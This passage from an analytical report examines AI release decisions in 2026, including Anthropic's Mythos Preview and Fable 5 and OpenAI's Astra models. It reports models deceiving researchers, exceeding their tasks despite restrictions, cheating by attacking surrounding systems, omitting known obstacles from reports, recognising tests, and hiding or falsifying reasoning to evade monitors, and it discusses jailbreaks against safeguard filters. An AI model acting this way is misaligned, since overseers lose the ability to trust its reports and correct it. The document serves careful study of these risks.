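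The best argument for this release is probably that it adds little risk. Xu and colleagues say that fully open models are still less capable than open-weight ones, and anyone who wants to misuse a model can download a stronger one. The release is too recent for its effects to count as evidence either way.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic made two release decisions about Claude Mythos Preview, and they rested on different evidence. The first was whether to let its own staff use the model. Early in training, the model looked so capable that Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before widespread internal use, which it had never done before. The review concerned the model's propensities, because Anthropic wanted to be sure that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026.

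The second decision was whether to give everyone else access. Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without human help. Largely because of this ability, Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not make the model generally available. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to organisations that maintain important software, on terms that restricted its use to cybersecurity work.

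According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview's propensities would not have stopped its release. The company called it its best-aligned model by nearly every available measure, but warned that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning given its abilities.

Anthropic also states that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model. Its low estimates of catastrophic risk under the policy didn't cover cybersecurity, which had its own section in the system card. The policy would therefore have allowed a release that the company considered unwise. Anthropic deserves credit for withholding the model anyway, but it means outsiders can't predict its decisions from its policy. A law like California's, which penalises a company for breaking its own published framework, would not have required Anthropic to withhold the model.

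TechSpot reported in June that about 150 organisations had used the model and found more than 10,000 critical flaws in their own systems. That is strong evidence that Anthropic was right about the model's ability. It is weaker evidence about how much safer the partners became, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone repairs it. (As Anthropic's figures for open-source software showed in May, repairs were far behind.)

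### One model under two sets of safeguards

Two months after it withheld Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a filter flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. The Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model without the cybersecurity filters. Anthropic also planned to offer a small number of biologists a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity ones.

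Since the abilities were the same, the decision rested on whether the filters worked. In ordinary tests, the filters stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks, but nobody in those tests was trying to get around them. Anthropic also paid outsiders to try. In more than 1,000 hours, they found no universal jailbreak, a method that gets past the safeguards on almost any request. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short period of testing. That progress is probably more informative than the 1,000 hours without success, because it suggests that a patient attacker could eventually get past the safeguards.

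Anthropic writes that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, and that it wants them to take enough time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them on a large scale. For that reason, it began to keep all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. The release therefore relied on monitoring as well as the filters.

Anthropic deliberately made the filters for biology too broad. In one test, models had to predict how changes to a harmless virus used in gene therapy would affect its outer shell. Anthropic's models had not been trained for this, but they did better than specialised protein models. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus, and Anthropic couldn't yet reliably tell the two uses apart. Fable 5 therefore passed most questions about biology and chemistry to the older model.

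Over 95% of sessions never triggered a filter, but this figure doesn't show how the affected sessions were spread across users. If one user in 50 is a biologist who triggers a filter in every session, and nobody else triggers one, only 2% of sessions are affected, but the biologists hardly get to use the new model.

Anthropic later suspended access to both models for a time before restoring it. It could do that only because nobody else had the weights.

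### Astra: Critical, and released

OpenAI concluded on 6 August 2026 that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra was at the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor all of the model's activity as an agent.

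Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws, but some of those flaws might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts then tried it on well-protected software, where it found previously unknown flaws. Based on these further tests, OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later.

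The policy allowed this because OpenAI judged that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The company considered both the risk that criminals might use Astra to cause severe harm and the risk that Astra might cause such harm by doing something unauthorised on its own. To prevent misuse, OpenAI had trained the model to resist jailbreaks. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker who keeps trying could still succeed. OpenAI also relied on filters, monitoring and stricter treatment of suspicious accounts.

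To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave its models very hard tasks and a tempting chance to cheat by attacking the systems around them. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. On 9 September, OpenAI updated the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how this test related to the model's training. Good behaviour on a test that resembles the training is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI also added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

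Outside testers had already found failures. Transformer reported that in AISI's simulated tests, Astra had gone well beyond its assigned task, sometimes despite explicit restrictions. AISI cautioned that Astra often considered that it might be in a simulation, so it might have behaved differently in a real situation.

OpenAI relied partly on monitoring Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal wrongdoing there, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to. These results weakened the safeguard, but OpenAI replied that Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. That argument is reasonable if the alignment tests are accurate, but the main purpose of monitoring is to catch wrongdoing when those tests are wrong.

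OpenAI released the model in stages. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks*, 2026). OpenAI initially restricted the most advanced cybersecurity uses to a small group of testers. It also revised several published benchmark results within about a day of its announcement, according to Forlini's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026).

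### GPT-6.1 Astra: withheld for its behaviour

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it said that it was holding the model back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites reports that in internal tests the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. Researchers had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

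That improvement may have been part of the problem. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). An agent that keeps looking for ways around obstacles is more useful than one that gives up, but it is also more likely to do something it shouldn't. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing cases of agents exceeding their instructions.

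In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, academics welcomed the decision but wanted someone outside the company to check such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He added that the published information didn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem doesn't necessarily fix its cause.

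That warning applies to OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, 50 days after it withheld GPT-6.1. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports that both went to paying ChatGPT users and to developers on the same day. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, summarises the system card. Both models were again rated Critical in cybersecurity, and GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI had released at the High level for AI self-improvement. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but when reporting on their work they more often left out obstacles they knew about, one of the kinds of dishonesty users would most want to avoid in an agent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that extra instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions, and that the models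 took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces.

The comparison with GPT-6 Astra seems to have strongly influenced the release decision. But Mowshowitz points out that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested, so it may behave worse than GPT-6 Astra even where the two score the same. Suppose a model oversteps its instructions in 1% of the tests it recognises and 5% of those it doesn't. If it recognises half of them, the testers will measure a rate of 3%. If a later version recognises 90%, they will measure 1.4%, although its behaviour in each situation hasn't changed.

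The other weakness is that the same rate of misbehaviour does more damage in a more capable model. If an agent oversteps once in 1,000 tasks and does $1,000 of damage each time, it does an average of $1 of damage per task. A stronger agent that oversteps once in 10,000 tasks but does $100,000 of damage each time averages $10 per task. A developer that accepts each new model because it behaves as well as the last one can therefore increase the total risk every time.

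### Staff who doubt the next releases

A week after the GPT-6.2 release, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). More than two dozen people familiar with the debate about the two companies' unreleased models said that these models are far more powerful than the public ones, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. Some wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

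The concerns covered both what models can do (capability) and what they tend to do (propensity). Reinforcement learning makes models better at many tasks, but also at getting a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Some sources said the most advanced models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the monitors.

Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, and what they said about hidden reasoning fits OpenAI's published results for Astra. But the sources were anonymous and Mills didn't survey employees, so the report doesn't show what share of employees agree. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter.

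An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic is right that keeping a model internal is not a complete solution, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. If a company finds a model too hard to control for a public release, it has to explain why it can control the model while its own staff use it to do research and write code.

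A company can withhold a model and still share what it produces. An unreleased version of Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, and mathematicians can now use the result. Mills reports that some people would like more access of this kind, where companies keep their strongest models internal and outsiders reach them through specific products. This would limit the range of uses, provided that the products didn't pass free text straight to the model as AI Dungeon did.

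### Was it capability, propensity or the safeguards?

| Decision | What mainly decided it | Kind of evidence | Can the developer withdraw the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, staged release | Convincing samples and uncertainty about misuse | Capability, mostly unmeasured | No |
| Claude Opus 4, stricter safeguards | A weapons threshold that Anthropic couldn't rule out | Capability | Yes |
| gpt-oss, open weights | Worst-case tests that stayed below the threshold | Capability | No |
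| Apertus 1.5, open weights | Safety benchmarks and manual checks in nine areas | Mixed | No |
| Mythos Preview, partners only | Its ability to find and exploit software flaws | Capability | Yes |
| Fable 5, public | Filters that testers had not fully bypassed | Safeguards | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, public in stages | New protections for a model at the Critical level | Safeguards and propensity | Yes |
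| GPT-6.1 Astra, withheld | Deception and unauthorised actions | Propensity | Nothing to withdraw |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, public | Alignment similar to that of GPT-6 Astra | Safeguards and propensity | Yes |

Whether a problem is a capability or a propensity affects what a developer can do about it. If it is a capability, the developer can reduce the risk by choosing who gets the model. A bank that uses Mythos Preview to repair its own software is safer for having it, even though a criminal with the same model would be dangerous. Choosing trustworthy users helps much less with a bad propensity. If a careful, honest company gives GPT-6.1 Astra access to its files, the model could still access something it shouldn't and give a false account of what it did.

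Developers can often change a model's propensities without making the model useless. OpenAI had a replacement for GPT-6.1 Astra within two months. Removing Mythos Preview's hacking skills would have been much harder, because they came with its general strength in coding.

A capability finding alone does little to determine whether a company releases a model. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could discover and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected software, and OpenAI found the same of GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic withheld its model, though its policy didn't require this, while OpenAI released Astra at the highest level in its framework. The companies differed mainly in whether they thought their safeguards were ready. Anthropic's release of Fable 5 supports this reading, because the model was no less capable than Mythos Preview but the company had better filters by June.

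As a result, decisions that used to depend on what a model can do now depend on how well its safeguards work, for which the evidence is newer and more limited. OpenAI released Astra only four weeks after its first warning about the model. Competition probably also affects how long a company thinks it can wait, though none of these developers lists it as a reason.

### Did breadth ever decide a release?

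OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 came closest to resting on uncertainty alone. The model had done nothing alarming in any particular test, and part of OpenAI's reason was that it didn't know what people would do with it. But OpenAI also had specific misuses in mind.

In the later cases, no developer refused to release a model on the grounds that people could use it for too many things to assess. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on health advice, hallucinations, conversations with users under 18 and much else, according to its system card. But when OpenAI explained in August why it was slowing down, it gave two specific reasons, the Hugging Face incident and Astra's possible rating in cybersecurity. Anthropic likewise withheld Mythos Preview because of one field.

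This doesn't refute the argument that a model's breadth makes its risks hard to bound. A company that followed the argument to its conclusion could never release a general-purpose model, so companies base their decisions on the harms they can name and leave the rest to monitoring. That is practical, but a harm nobody has named is unlikely to delay a release.

Withholding a general-purpose model means giving up more benefits than withholding a narrow one. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of its skill in cybersecurity, it also withheld the model's abilities in law, medicine and every other field. Anthropic's scientists later used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold, which gives some idea of the benefits a general delay can postpone. With the filters on Fable 5, Anthropic tried to withhold only the dangerous abilities. The filters worked better for cybersecurity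 than for biology, where Anthropic had to block most of the field to be confident of blocking the small part it feared.

### Why a harmless outcome doesn't show that caution was mistaken

A precaution against an unlikely harm will usually look unnecessary afterwards, so one case can't show that developers are too cautious. This applies to GPT-2, which people often call a false alarm because OpenAI warned of misuse and then found no strong evidence of it. Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous model has a 30% chance of doing visible harm in its first year. If the year passes quietly, the chance that the model is dangerous falls only to about 7%. Ten such releases in a row would still have a 74% chance of passing without visible harm. For a hundred releases that chance would be only 5%, so a quiet record that long could show that developers are too cautious.

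The precaution may also be why the outcome was harmless, as it may have been in the quiet month after GLM-5.3's release. GPT-6.1 Astra has no outcome to observe because the public never used it.

By the same reasoning, developers can't claim every month without apparent harm as a success. GPT-2 is more informative than most cases because OpenAI eventually published the full model and no wave of misuse followed, so an immediate release would probably have done little harm too. OpenAI couldn't have known that in February 2019, and for most people waiting meant nine months without a text generator that often became incoherent after a few paragraphs. The better criticism is that OpenAI made the decision with hardly any measurements of what the model would let people do. That criticism could have been fair even if the model had turned out to be dangerous.
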